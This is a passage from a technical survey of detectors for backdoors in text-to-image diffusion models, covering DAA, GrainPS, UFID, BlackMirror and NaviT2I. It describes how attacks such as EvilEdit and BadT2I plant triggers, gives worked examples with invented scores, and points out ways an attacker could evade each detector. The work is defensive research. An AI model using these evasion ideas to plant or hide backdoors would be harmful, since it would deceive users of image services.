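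Neither version of DAA reliably detected BadT2I. In these tests, BadT2I's trigger was an invisible character before a word such as "dog", which made the model draw a cat instead. An AUROC of about 61% is not much better than guessing. Flagging every prompt in an evenly split test would give an F1 of 67%, higher than either version achieved.

In the final journal version, which covers six attack scenarios, Wang and colleagues report an average F1 of 79.3% and an AUROC of 86.3%. In *TokenScanner*, Liu and Zhang (2026) later reported much lower average AUROCs of 63% for DAA-I and 64% for DAA-S across 15 attack settings.

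Wang and colleagues also varied parts of the method one at a time, and the choice of token mattered most. When they replaced the end-of-prompt token with the start-of-prompt token, the average AUROC fell to 67% for DAA-I and 64% for DAA-S. Averaging over all tokens was about as bad. This is good evidence that the end-of-prompt token carries a signal of its own, at least in these five attacks.

Both versions did best with windows in the first few denoising steps, when attention changes most. DAA-I needs only five steps and DAA-S six, so they can stop a prompt before the picture is finished. Starting the DAA-S window at step 3 instead of step 1, with the same span of five steps, reduced its F1 on the training prompts from 83% to almost zero.

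Changing the end-of-prompt token's special stability value from −10 to −1, the value of all the other tokens, lowered the average AUROC by less than a point. The measure used to compare maps had a larger effect on individual attacks, and no single measure was best for all of them. With SSIM, a standard measure of how similar two images look, DAA-S improved from 80% to 86% on EvilEdit and from 61% to 71% on BadT2I, but fell from 98% to 83% on IBA.

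Wang and colleagues tried to evade their own detector with a version of EvilEdit that left out the end-of-prompt token when rewriting the cross-attention weights. The attack success rate fell from 80% to 56%, while DAA-S's AUROC on the prompts that still worked fell only from 86% to 83%. The change would therefore gain an attacker little, although this was one simple attempt at evasion. An attacker using another method could also penalise unusual attention during training.

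DAA relies on the trigger disturbing how attention shifts from the end-of-prompt token, which summarises the whole prompt, to the individual words, though the trigger no longer has to make all the attention maps look alike. "A tq dog on a beach" is a hard case because everything except the animal is normal, so the end-of-prompt token still has an ordinary beach to summarise.

### GrainPS: does "dog" still mean dog?

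Xu and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that a trigger may affect only some of the objects in a prompt, so they examine the objects one at a time. They also examine the keys and values in cross-attention instead of the attention maps. The keys and values depend only on the text, because each layer computes them by multiplying the token embeddings by fixed weight matrices, while an attention map also depends on the unfinished picture.

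The keys and values for "beautiful cat" are very similar to those for "cat" in a clean model, but very different in a model where EvilEdit has made "beautiful cat" a trigger. Xu and colleagues call this difference semantics misalignment and report that it also appears with Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and personalization backdoors.

With EvilEdit, the misalignment follows directly from how the attack works. If c_tr is the embedding of the trigger phrase and c_ta that of the target, the attack replaces a weight matrix W with the matrix W* that minimises

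‖W*c_tr − Wc_ta‖² + λ‖W* − W‖²

The first term makes the trigger's keys and values match the target's in the original model. The second keeps the new weights close to the old ones so that other prompts still work. For "tq dog", a successful edit has to produce keys and values close to those of "zebra". A detector that compares "tq dog" with "dog" therefore measures a change that the attack requires.

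GrainPS makes this comparison in four steps:

1. A language tool called spaCy labels the part of speech of each word and picks out the object words. In "a tq dog on a beach", these are "dog" and "beach".
2. GrainPS pairs every word in the prompt with every object word. Six words and two object words make 12 pairs, such as "tq dog", "tq beach" and "on dog".
3. It runs each pair and the object word alone through the text encoder, then calculates a semantics alignment score for the pair.
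4. It counts how often each word produces a score that is too low.

The score starts with the cosine similarity between the pair and the object word in each cross-attention layer, averaged over the layers. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A prompt without a trigger can also produce a low value, because ordinary words change the meaning of their neighbours. For example, a motorcycle store is quite different from a store in general, so the keys and values for "motorcycle store" differ from those for "store".

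To correct for such cases, GrainPS makes the same comparison in BERT, a separate language model that the attacker has not touched, and subtracts the result:

SA = Sim_attention(pair, object) − Sim_BERT(pair, object)

If the change in meaning is large in both models, both similarities are low and largely cancel out. A strongly negative score means that the change is much larger in the image model than in BERT.

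These invented scores are for four of the pairs in the example:

| Pair | Compared with | Similarity in cross-attention | Similarity in BERT | SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog | dog | 0.92 | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| tq dog | dog | 0.50 | 0.88 | −0.38 |
| tq beach | beach | 0.80 | 0.87 | −0.07 |
| on beach | beach | 0.88 | 0.94 | −0.06 |

The threshold is −0.29, so only "tq dog" is suspicious. Low scores count double when the two words are next to each other in the prompt, which gives "tq" a count of 2. A Rickrolling trigger would probably have distorted "beach" as well, for a count of 3. Xu and colleagues state that the count must exceed 2, but a trigger that distorts only one neighbouring object would then always go undetected. Since GrainPS catches most EvilEdit prompts, a count of 2 is probably enough in practice.

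The count is for a particular word, so GrainPS locates the trigger as it flags the prompt, without generating extra images.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean prompts. They scored every pair in 1,000 MS-COCO captions and averaged the lowest 5% of the scores. The average barely changed with the number of captions, staying between −0.275 and −0.291 for samples of 10 to 10,000. Because of how the threshold is calculated, some clean pairs fall below it. A ten-word prompt with three object words has 30 pairs, so one low score in a clean prompt would be unremarkable. GrainPS therefore counts the low scores instead of flagging a prompt for a single one.

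### How well GrainPS worked

For each of four attacks, Xu and colleagues trained six backdoored versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested each one on 300 clean and 300 triggered prompts, using the same threshold throughout. The last two columns give the F1 scores for finding the trigger word with GrainPS and with T2IShield's search.

| Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 | Finding the trigger | T2IShield's search |
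|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99.1% | 94.5% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 79.1% |
| VillanDiffusion | 94.2% | 92.0% | 93.1% | 93.1% | 91.1% |
| Personalization | 91.0% | 86.9% | 88.4% | 87.5% | 9.4% |
| EvilEdit | 84.0% | 90.6% | 86.9% | 83.6% | 0.0% |

T2IShield's search found none of EvilEdit's two-word triggers, which its cuts can split. GrainPS puts the two words together on purpose.

GrainPS's weakest result is its precision on EvilEdit. With equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, that precision implies that GrainPS flagged roughly 17% of the clean prompts, compared with about 1% for Rickrolling. EvilEdit may shift the keys and values of harmless phrases as well as those of the trigger, and a threshold set on an unaltered model would not account for this.

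Xu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. When a single low score was enough to flag a prompt, F1 fell by about ten points on EvilEdit, eight on the personalization backdoor and seven on VillanDiffusion. Removing the BERT correction lowered F1 by about four points on EvilEdit and two on the personalization backdoor, and barely changed it on VillanDiffusion. The correction helps most when a trigger changes only one object, because the trigger's effect then looks more like that of an ordinary adjective.

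GrainPS still depends on a trigger working when it stands next to an object word without the rest of the sentence. This suits "tq dog" but not IBA, whose triggers are sentence structures, and GrainPS would also break up a longer trigger such as BadT2I's "I like this photo." The four attacks in the paper did not include IBA or BadT2I's longer trigger.

The position of the trigger can matter too. If an attacker hides a Cyrillic letter in the only object word of a prompt, both sides of every comparison contain the trigger. The keys and values from the two sides should then agree, even though both represent the attacker's target.

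## UFID and BlackMirror: judging a prompt by its pictures

T2IShield, DAA and GrainPS all read values from inside the model, which a customer of a closed image service cannot do. UFID (Guan and colleagues, AAAI 2025) and BlackMirror (March 2026) need only prompts and pictures.

Checking the generated pictures has an advantage even for a defender who can inspect the model's internals. An attacker might train the model so that its attention maps look ordinary, but the attack succeeds only if the target appears in the picture, wherever the backdoor sits in the model.

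One picture is weak evidence, though, because image models leave out things users asked for and add things nobody mentioned, even without a backdoor. Both detectors therefore alter the prompt, generate more pictures, and look for content that stays the same when it should have changed.

### A forerunner for image classifiers

The approach comes from earlier work on classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed classes such as digits or road signs. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, trained a digit classifier with a backdoor, so that a small square in the bottom-right corner made it classify any digit as a 7. They blended pictures of other digits into a picture of an 8, and found that the classifier's output varied from one blend to the next when the square was absent but was always 7 when it was present.

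STRIP measures how varied the answers are by their entropy, which is low when one answer dominates. It flags an input if the entropy is too low. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean inputs, STRIP let through less than 1% of triggered ones overall across three image datasets.

Gao and colleagues describe this as turning the attacker's strength into a weakness, because a trigger that works on any input also keeps the model's output constant when a defender changes everything else. STRIP therefore depends on the trigger dominating the rest of the input.

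The method needs two changes to work on a text-to-image model, because a defender cannot blend prompts the way one blends pictures, and a generated picture has no class label to count.

### How UFID scores a prompt

UFID adds words to the prompt and measures how similar the resulting pictures are:

1. Append random phrases to the prompt to make four variants. The phrases come from a pool of unrelated ones, such as "Iron Man" and "Kitchen Dish Washer".
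2. Generate a picture from each variant.
3. Turn each picture into an embedding with CLIP's image encoder.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings.
5. Combine the similarities into one score and flag the prompt if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, the user receives the picture from the original prompt.

The score treats the pictures as points in a graph, with a line between every two points whose weight is their similarity. Its name, graph density, refers to how strong the lines are overall. For M pictures, the formula is

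density = Σ S(m, n) / (M(M − 1))

where S(m, n) is the similarity of pictures m and n, and the sum counts each pair once. Four pictures form six pairs, but M(M − 1) is 12, so the density is half the average similarity. The formulas leave it unclear whether the picture from the original prompt also joins the graph, which would raise the number of pairs to ten.

Suppose the prompt is "a boat on a lake" and the model has a backdoor that replaces the whole picture with a whale. These similarities are invented, as are the last two phrases:

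| Phrases added to the two prompts | Clean prompt | Triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Iron Man, dishwasher | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Iron Man, trumpet | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Iron Man, snow leopard | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| dishwasher, trumpet | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| dishwasher, snow leopard | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| trumpet, snow leopard | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Graph density | 0.375 | 0.465 |

The clean pictures all contain a boat and a lake, but each also contains something new. The triggered pictures all show a whale, so they are more alike.

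Adding words at the end keeps the original wording intact, so a two-word trigger such as EvilEdit's "beautiful cat" stays in every variant. But if a prompt already fills the 77-token limit and the software cuts off the excess, the added phrases never reach the model, and all four variants are the same prompt.

Detection accuracy depends heavily on the choice of image encoder. For VillanDiffusion on a set of Pokémon captions, Guan and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.97 with different versions of CLIP, but only 0.64 and 0.68 with two encoders trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The gap was similar for Rickrolling. Perhaps an encoder trained to label photographs measures the similarity between cartoon creatures poorly.

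### Where the threshold comes from

To set the threshold, UFID generates one picture from each of 20 clean prompts. It calculates each picture's average similarity to the other 19 and uses the highest average as the threshold.

As printed, this rule compares two numbers on different scales. The threshold is an ordinary average, which can be close to 1, while the graph density is half an average and cannot exceed 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 would let every prompt through, including the boat prompt with the trigger, which has a density of 0.465. The reported detection rates would then be impossible, so the software presumably puts both numbers on the same scale.

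A deeper problem is that the threshold depends on how similar pictures of 20 different prompts are, while the score depends on how similar pictures from four versions of one prompt are. Pictures of a dog, a kitchen and a mountain have less in common than four pictures of a boat on a lake. If the most typical of the 20 clean pictures has an average similarity of 0.62 to the rest, the clean boat prompt's score of 0.75 is above the threshold and UFID rejects it.

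Guan and colleagues' tests probably hide much of this problem because the prompts came from two narrow sets of captions, one for celebrity faces and one for Pokémon. Two unrelated captions from the first set both produce a face, so even pictures from different prompts are fairly similar and the threshold is high. On a public service, where people ask for all sorts of pictures, the threshold would be lower and more clean prompts would exceed it. This fits the later finding in *BlackMirror* that UFID flagged about half of the clean prompts in a more varied test.

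Taking the highest average also makes the threshold depend on how many clean prompts the defender uses. The maximum of a larger sample tends to be higher, so a defender who collects more prompts will usually set a higher threshold and miss more triggers. Guan and colleagues noticed that performance dropped slightly when they used very many clean prompts and suggested that the extra prompts added noise, but the way the threshold is set could explain the drop.

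### UFID's own results

Guan and colleagues tested UFID on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with backdoors from three attack families. They used 90% of each set of captions for training and took the test prompts from the remaining 10%.

| Attack | Target | AUROC, faces | AUROC, Pokémon |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | One fixed picture of a cat | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Rickrolling, whole-prompt | A drawing of a bird with blue eyes | 0.90 | 0.91 |
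| Rickrolling, attribute | A black-and-white photo | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Personalization | A cat toy | 0.82 | 0.81 |

One would expect this order from a method that measures how similar the images are. VillanDiffusion produces the same image every time. The whole-prompt version of Rickrolling produces a different bird each time, but always from the same description. Adding a black-and-white filter or replacing one object with a toy still lets the user's subject vary.

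UFID's precision and recall also indicate how often it rejected clean prompts. If each test had equal numbers of clean and triggered captions, as the set-up implies, the false-positive rate ranged from about 8% for VillanDiffusion on faces to 28% for the personalization backdoor on Pokémon.

### What the proof establishes

Guan and colleagues justify UFID with a causal argument. The words of a clean prompt determine the picture. A backdoor attack links the trigger directly to the target, and this link overrides the ordinary path from words to picture, so changing the other words in a triggered prompt should have little effect.

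The UFID paper supports this argument with a proof, but only for unconditional models, which take no prompt. For these models, UFID adds a little Gaussian noise to the input instead of adding a phrase to a prompt. Let σ_c be the variance of the pictures generated from clean inputs, meaning how much they differ from one another, and σ_b the variance of those generated from triggered inputs. The proof starts with a lemma that when the extra noise raises the variance of the input from 1 to ρ², both σ_c and σ_b are divided by ρ².

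The proof then assumes that σ_c ≥ σ_b + ρ². Subtracting σ_b and dividing both sides by ρ² gives

σ_c/ρ² − σ_b/ρ² ≥ 1

so clean pictures still vary more after the defender adds noise. However, the assumption already stated that clean pictures vary more, and by a wide margin. The proof shows only that some of the gap remains. If σ_c is 5, σ_b is 1 and ρ² is 2, the gap is 4 before the defender adds noise and 2 afterwards.

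This undercuts the original intuition that altering the input makes clean pictures vary widely while triggered ones change little. In the lemma, altering the input makes clean pictures more alike. The proof also sets ρ² to 2, as if the defender added noise at full strength, but the method adds it with a weight of 0.01. Finally, the proof assumes that the model's pictures follow a Gaussian distribution, which Guan and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

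UFID may still work despite these problems. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 1.00 on models that don't take prompts. The text version arguably has a simpler justification than the proof, since a phrase like "Iron Man" names a new subject that a clean model should usually draw. But only experiments can confirm that image models respond to language this way.

Guan and colleagues also tested an attacker who mixed clean pictures into the target images. UFID became less accurate, but the backdoor stopped producing the target.

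### BadT2I and the agreement score

The assumption that triggered pictures are more alike fails for BadT2I. In the object version that Guan and colleagues describe, an invisible character makes the model treat the word "motorbike" as "bike". A triggered prompt about a motorbike in the rain gives a bicycle in the rain, and adding "Iron Man" changes the picture as much as it would without the trigger. Guan and colleagues concede that the graph densities of clean and triggered prompts are hard to tell apart.

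Their remedy is to check whether the picture matches the prompt. CLIP can place text and pictures in the same space, so the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and the picture's embedding measures how well they agree. UFID subtracts this agreement from the graph density, which it first multiplies by M − 1 to bring the two numbers closer in scale:

combined score = (M − 1) · density − agreement

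With four pictures and a density of 0.375, the first term is 1.125 whether the prompt is clean or triggered. If the agreement is 0.32 for a motorbike and 0.27 for a bicycle, subtracting it gives scores of 0.805 and 0.855. The mismatch raises the score even though the pictures are equally varied.

Guan and colleagues tested the combined score on 100 prompts written by ChatGPT for each version of BadT2I. They report AUROCs of 0.90 for the patch version, 0.94 for the object version and 0.86 for the style version. They don't report an AUROC for graph density alone, so it is unclear how much the agreement score adds.

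Later measurements make the results harder to explain. *BlackMirror* reports that average agreement on BadT2I models was 0.321 for clean prompts, 0.305 when the backdoor turned a dog into a cat, 0.320 when it added a patch, and 0.319 when it made the picture black and white. But VillanDiffusion reduced agreement from 0.292 to 0.198. Graph density is of little help either, since the average similarity between pictures differed by less than 0.02 on BadT2I.

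A small difference in averages can still produce a high AUROC if scores barely vary from prompt to prompt, but in *BlackMirror*'s plots the agreement scores of clean and triggered prompts overlap heavily. The patch result is the most puzzling, because a patch in the corner hardly affects how well the rest of the picture fits the prompt. *BlackMirror* did not test the combined score, and the two papers used different prompts and targets, so the disagreement is unresolved.

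### BlackMirror: checking the picture item by item

CLIP's agreement score is too coarse because it covers the whole picture. A zebra on a beach still matches most of "a beautiful cat on a beach". BlackMirror instead lists what is in the picture, compares the list with the prompt, and tests whether any discrepancy persists in new pictures. It uses two openly available models, neither of which needs training for the task. Qwen-8B, a language model, reads the prompt, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, answers questions about pictures.

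The first stage, MirrorMatch, looks for discrepancies:

1. The language model lists the objects in the prompt.
2. The vision-language model lists the objects in the picture five times. BlackMirror keeps only objects that appear in at least three of the five lists, which removes many trivial or mistaken ones.
3. The language model compares the two lists, treating synonyms as matches. An object on both lists is safe, an object only in the picture is new, and an object only in the prompt is lost.

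New and lost objects are suspicious, but they alone don't prove that a prompt contains a trigger. When *BlackMirror* skipped the second stage, the false-positive rate averaged 93%, because pictures often differ from their prompts for ordinary reasons.

The second stage, MirrorVerify, checks whether the discrepancy is stable:

1. Remove randomly chosen safe objects from the prompt to create variants, and generate five new pictures. The trigger should survive because the safe objects appeared as requested.
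2. For each suspicious object, ask the vision-language model whether each new picture contains it.
3. Turn the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" into a probability. If the scores are l_yes and l_no, the probability is e^(l_yes) / (e^(l_yes) + e^(l_no)).
4. Average the probability of "yes" for a new object, or of "no" for a lost one. Flag the prompt if the highest average exceeds 0.999.

One of the test prompts in *BlackMirror* is "A beautiful cat lies down next to a backpack", where EvilEdit's trigger "beautiful cat" produces a zebra. Suppose the picture shows a zebra and a backpack on some grass. The backpack is safe, so BlackMirror can remove it and generate pictures of "A beautiful cat lies down". With invented probabilities, the check might go like this:

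| Suspicious object | Probability of "yes" in the five pictures | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra (new) | 0.9999, 0.9998, 0.9999, 0.9997, 0.9999 | 0.9998 |
| Grass (new) | 0.9990, 0.9700, 0.0400, 0.9900, 0.1500 | 0.6298 |
| Cat (lost) | 0.0010, 0.0300, 0.0020, 0.0040, 0.0030 | 0.9920 |

BlackMirror flags the prompt because the zebra appears in all five pictures, while the grass appears in only some of them. The missing cat alone would not have triggered the flag, even though its stability is above 0.99. The threshold is so high that a single doubtful answer can prevent an alarm. If the probability for the zebra dropped to 0.99 in one of the five pictures, its average would be about 0.998 and the prompt would pass.

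Two similar checks run alongside the one for objects. For patches, the vision-language model checks whether any region looks pasted in. For styles, it chooses from six options: oil painting, watercolour, sketch, black-and-white, cyberpunk and pixel art. In both cases, the second stage accepts a discrepancy as stable if "yes" scores higher than "no", with no strict threshold. An alarm from any of the three checks flags the prompt. All three use the same pictures. Unlike a similarity score, an alarm comes with an explanation, such as an unexpected zebra.

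### How well BlackMirror worked

*BlackMirror* tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with eight attack settings and two targets for each. A language model wrote the prompts in the style of photo captions, and half of them contained a trigger.

| Attack | First target | F1 | False positives | Second target | F1 | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, object | Dog to cat | 87.0% | 14.3% | Motorbike to bike | 60.5% | 20.0% |
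| EvilEdit | Cat to zebra | 85.7% | 10.3% | Dog to cat | 88.4% | 10.3% |
| Personalization | Dog to cat | 97.8% | 0.0% | Backpack to clock | 85.7% | 13.3% |
| Rickrolling, whole-prompt | Dog to cat | 98.0% | 4.0% | Dog to bird | 98.0% | 4.0% |
| VillanDiffusion | Fixed picture | 80.0% | 28.1% | Another fixed picture | 94.1% | 8.0% |
| BadT2I, patch | Boya Tower | 90.6% | 16.0% | A patch called "Mark" | 89.3% | 24.0% |
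| Rickrolling, attribute | Black-and-white | 90.9% | 20.0% | Pixel art | 98.0% | 4.0% |
| BadT2I, style | Black-and-white | 85.7% | 28.0% | Oil painting | 93.9% | 4.0% |
| Average | | 89.5% | 15.1% | | 88.5% | 11.0% |

Recall averaged 95% for the first targets and 90% for the second. The method handles swapped objects, patches and styles as well as whole-picture attacks, a clear advance on measuring similarity alone. Much of the improvement comes from the two-stage procedure. Qwen2.5-VL used directly as a detector had an average F1 of only 69% for the first targets, and applying CLIP to separate regions of the picture gave 71%.

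The number of new pictures matters more for some attacks than others. The false-positive rate for VillanDiffusion fell from 56% with one picture to 28% with five, but for BadT2I's patch it stopped improving after three.

BlackMirror did worst on the backdoor that turns motorbikes into bikes, catching only 52% of triggered prompts, probably because of how MirrorMatch compares lists. It instructs the language model to treat two objects as the same if one is a typical example of the other or if they usually look alike. This avoids false alarms over "puppy" and "dog", but it may also match a bike to a motorbike. An attacker could escape detection by choosing a target close to what the user asked for, though this would rule out many harmful targets.

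The style results are less general than they seem because all three target styles are among the six that the detector can choose from. A backdoor that turned pictures into stained glass would have no matching option, so the vision-language model would have to answer "none" or pick a wrong style. The fixed list contradicts *BlackMirror*'s claim that the style check needs no prior knowledge of specific styles.

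The individual percentages also come from small samples. *BlackMirror* describes 200 prompts for each attack, but the results for the first targets are all consistent with a test of only 50. A recall of 96%, for example, would mean catching 24 of 25 triggered prompts, so one more miss would lower it by four points. The paper's text also gives false positive rates below 5% for BadT2I and EvilEdit on swapped objects, but its results table lists 14.3% and 10.3%.

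The false-positive rates may be distorted because *BlackMirror* counted a triggered prompt as benign if it failed to produce the target. The VillanDiffusion figures are consistent with 18 successful triggers and 32 benign prompts. Half of the 50 prompts contained a trigger, so seven of those 32 probably contained one but did not produce pictures that passed as the target. Some of the nine false alarms may therefore have been for prompts that did contain a trigger.

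There is also uncertainty about the threshold of 0.999, which *BlackMirror* picked using the first set of targets. On BadT2I's dog-to-cat swap, a threshold of 0.5 caught every successful trigger but flagged half of the benign prompts. At 0.9999, recall fell to 50%. Recall also rose from 84% to 90% when the threshold went from 0.99 to 0.999. Raising the threshold cannot increase recall on the same scores, so those figures must come from different runs. Average F1 on the second set of targets is only a point lower, which is better evidence that the chosen value carries over.

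### When a stable discrepancy is innocent

BlackMirror relies on ordinary discrepancies disappearing when the prompt changes, but some won't. The prompt "a surfer at sunset" doesn't mention a surfboard, but one will probably appear in every picture. It would then count as a new object with high stability, like the zebra. The high threshold helps only if the board is missing or hard to see in at least one picture.

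Removing safe objects can also fail. The BadT2I test prompt "A dog rests", for example, contains only one object. If a cat replaces the dog, no safe object is left to remove, so the five new pictures can differ from the first only because of their random starting noise. A tendency of the model, such as always drawing a resting animal on a bed, could then persist as reliably as a backdoor.

A trigger can also be part of the word for a safe object. The Rickrolling prompts include "A dog sitting in a canôe on a lake", where the trigger is the letter "ô". If the picture shows a cat in a canoe, the canoe counts as safe, and removing the word also removes the trigger. BlackMirror still caught all the successful Rickrolling triggers in both sets of targets, so this rarely mattered in the tests. An attacker who knew the method could place triggers in such words.

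### A verdict on the prompt

*BlackMirror* describes its task as detecting backdoored models, but its procedure takes one prompt and its picture and returns a decision about that prompt, and its tests also count prompts rather than models. In practice, it does the same job as UFID and could also serve as a filter in front of a closed service.

An alarm suggests that the model has a backdoor, because a trigger has no effect on a model without one. But a prompt that raises no alarm provides almost no information about the model as a whole.

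## NaviT2I: masking each word and measuring the model's reaction

NaviT2I removes the words of a prompt one at a time and measures how much the values inside the model change during the first denoising step. By contrast, UFID and BlackMirror need finished pictures, and T2IShield relies on the trigger dominating the attention maps. Zhai and colleagues presented NaviT2I at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in 2025, after first circulating it as NaviDet.

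NaviT2I does not rely on trigger dominance. When a trigger only adds a patch to the corner of a picture, the user's other words still determine the rest. Zhai and colleagues argue that removing such a trigger nevertheless disturbs the network more than removing an ordinary word. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) agrees with them that older detectors, which expect an effect on the whole picture, work less well when a trigger changes only the style.

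### What happens when a word disappears

Zhai and colleagues first looked for this disturbance using neuron coverage, a crude measure from software testing: the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a set level. They masked one token of a prompt and recorded how much the coverage changed at each denoising step. They did this for trigger tokens, for ordinary tokens in triggered prompts and for tokens in clean prompts, averaging over 500 samples for each of four attacks.

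Masking a trigger token changed the coverage more than masking a token in a clean prompt did, and the difference was largest in the first few steps. Zhai and colleagues called this effect "early-step activation variation".

Masking the ordinary tokens in triggered prompts changed almost nothing under Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, as trigger dominance predicts. Under BadT2I and EvilEdit, masking them changed the coverage because those words still shaped the picture, so the trigger stood out less clearly.

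### Why the first step may be enough

NaviT2I uses only the first denoising step, so it can be very fast. Zhai and colleagues support this choice with a theorem about how quickly the prompt's influence fades.

The theorem describes an ideal model trained on a finite set of pictures. At each step, this model's best guess at the finished picture is a weighted average of the training pictures, where

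weight of picture x ∝ p(x|c) · exp(−‖xₜ − x‖² / 2σₜ²)

Here xₜ is the noisy picture, σₜ is the amount of noise left in it, and p(x|c) is the probability of picture x given the prompt c. The prompt affects only the first factor. The second factor gives more weight to training pictures that are close to the noisy one, and its influence increases as the noise decreases.

Suppose the model can generate only two pictures, one of a boat and one of a dog. The boat has a probability of 0.9 under the prompt "boat" and 0.1 under the prompt "dog". Suppose also that the noisy picture is slightly closer to the boat, and that its squared distances to the two pictures differ by 1.

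| Noise σₜ | Weight on the boat, prompt "boat" | Weight on the boat, prompt "dog" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 1.00000 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 |

With a lot of noise, the prompt decides almost everything. Once little noise is left, the model completes the boat even if the user has just changed the prompt to "dog". For any two prompts c and c′, the theorem limits the difference between the model's noise predictions ε:

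‖ε(xₜ, t, c) − ε(xₜ, t, c′)‖ ≤ O( (1/α) · exp(−1/(2σₜ²)) )

The number α comes from the assumption that, for every prompt, each training picture has a probability between α and 1 − α. The O notation omits constants, including the number of training pictures.

This is a strong assumption. Probabilities add up to 1, so with a billion training pictures α can be at most a billionth, and 1/α is at least a billion. The exponential would then have to shrink below a billionth to compensate, which happens only when σₜ is about 0.16 or less. The prompt's influence probably fades much sooner, because the formula also sets the difference in squared distances to 1, and real pictures can be much further apart than that. But a defender cannot use the theorem to choose the step at which to measure.

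A backdoor with one fixed target picture, such as VillanDiffusion's, also nearly violates the assumption. When the prompt contains the trigger, the target has a probability of nearly 1 and every other picture nearly 0, so α is close to 0 and the bound becomes useless. The proof also has a smaller error, because it bounds the square of the difference where the theorem has the difference itself. Correcting this makes the guaranteed decay slower, though still exponential.

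The theorem applies to all prompts alike. It gives a reason to expect any word to have little effect late in the process, but not to expect a trigger to have more effect than an ordinary word early on. The evidence for that larger early effect comes from experiments.

In one experiment, Zhai and colleagues switched prompts partway through generation. They gave a BadT2I model the prompt "A dog is laying next to a couch" with the invisible trigger for the first few of 50 steps, then removed the trigger. The backdoor still worked. When they started with the clean prompt and added the trigger later, the image was clean, even though the model used the triggered prompt for more of the steps. A Rickrolling model behaved the same way with a prompt about a pizza on a wooden board.

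These are examples from two attacks, not a count over many prompts, but they are consistent with another observation by Zhai and colleagues, that the model's predictions for different prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.9999 after only eight steps.

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* argues against relying on a single step. In its analysis, the gap between a triggered run and a normal one can carry over from each step to the next:

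gap at the next step ≤ L · (gap now) + new disturbance

L limits how much the model can widen an existing gap. Small disturbances could therefore build up into a larger gap that a detector would miss at step one. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it allows this growth but doesn't prove that it happens.

For the attacks Zhai and colleagues tested, detection became gradually less accurate the later they measured. An attacker who trains the denoising network could still try to delay the trigger's effect until a later step. The theorem would not rule this out, because it describes a model that has learned its training pictures perfectly, and a model with such a backdoor might not behave that way.

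### How NaviT2I scores a prompt

Neuron coverage is too crude to judge individual prompts, so NaviT2I uses a finer measure:

1. Leave out the stopwords, which are very common words such as "a" and "the". For each remaining token, make a copy of the prompt with padding in place of that token. The other tokens keep their positions.
2. Run the original prompt and each copy through the text encoder and one denoising step, starting from the same random noise. Any difference in the results must then come from the missing token.
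3. Measure how much each layer's output changes between the original and the copy, and add up the changes over all layers.
4. Divide the total by the distance between the two prompts' text embeddings.
5. Divide the largest of the resulting values by the average of the ordinary ones, meaning those below the 75th percentile.

In step 3, most layers produce a grid of N × d numbers, and NaviT2I takes the average absolute change:

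δ(c, cₖ) = (1/(N·d)) · Σ |A(c) − A(cₖ)|

A is the layer's output, c is the original prompt, and cₖ is the copy without token k. Because the measure is an average, a large layer gets no more weight than a small one. Convolutional layers, which process neighbouring regions of the picture together, produce a stack of grids called channels. For these layers, NaviT2I averages each channel over the whole picture, then compares the averages.

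Step 4 is there because some words mean more than others. Removing "woman" from a prompt changes its meaning a lot, so a strong reaction is normal. If D(c, cₖ) is the Euclidean distance between the two embeddings, the value for token k is

Vₖ = (sum of δ over all layers) / D(c, cₖ)

Suppose a backdoor adds a patch to the picture whenever the prompt contains "latte". One user asks for "a young woman drinking hot latte" and another for "a young woman drinking hot tea". With invented numbers, and with the first four words reacting identically in both prompts, the values might be:

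| Masked word | Change in the network | Shift in the text embedding | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| young | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| woman | 4.4 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| drinking | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| hot | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| latte (triggered prompt) | 12.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| tea (clean prompt) | 3.9 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

The triggered prompt has the values (1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 4.0). Their 75th percentile is 1.2, and NaviT2I leaves out everything at or above it. The other three values average 1.0, so the score is 4.0/1.0 = 4.0. The clean prompt has the values (1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 1.3). Its percentile and average are the same, so its score is 1.3/1.0 = 1.3.

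The score compares values within a single prompt, so doubling all of a model's internal values doesn't change it. If a prompt has only one word that isn't a stopword, the formula gives no score because there are no ordinary values left to average.

The division in step 4 makes sense for backdoors in the denoising network, where a small change in the text can cause a large reaction. It is harder to justify for Rickrolling, which alters the text encoder. Removing a Rickrolling trigger changes the embedding from that of the attacker's prompt to that of the user's, so the text shift is also large, and dividing by it should weaken the signal. NaviT2I still detects Rickrolling very well. Zhai and colleagues' ablations, which changed one part of the method at a time, do not include a version without the division, so it is unclear what this step contributes.

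### The threshold

NaviT2I needs only clean prompts to set its threshold. The defender scores a collection of them, fits a bell curve to the scores, and flags any new prompt that scores above

τ = μ + 1.2σ

where μ is the mean of the clean scores and σ their standard deviation. If clean prompts average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the threshold is 1.86. The "latte" prompt is well above it and the "tea" prompt passes. If the scores really followed a bell curve, about one clean prompt in nine would exceed the threshold.

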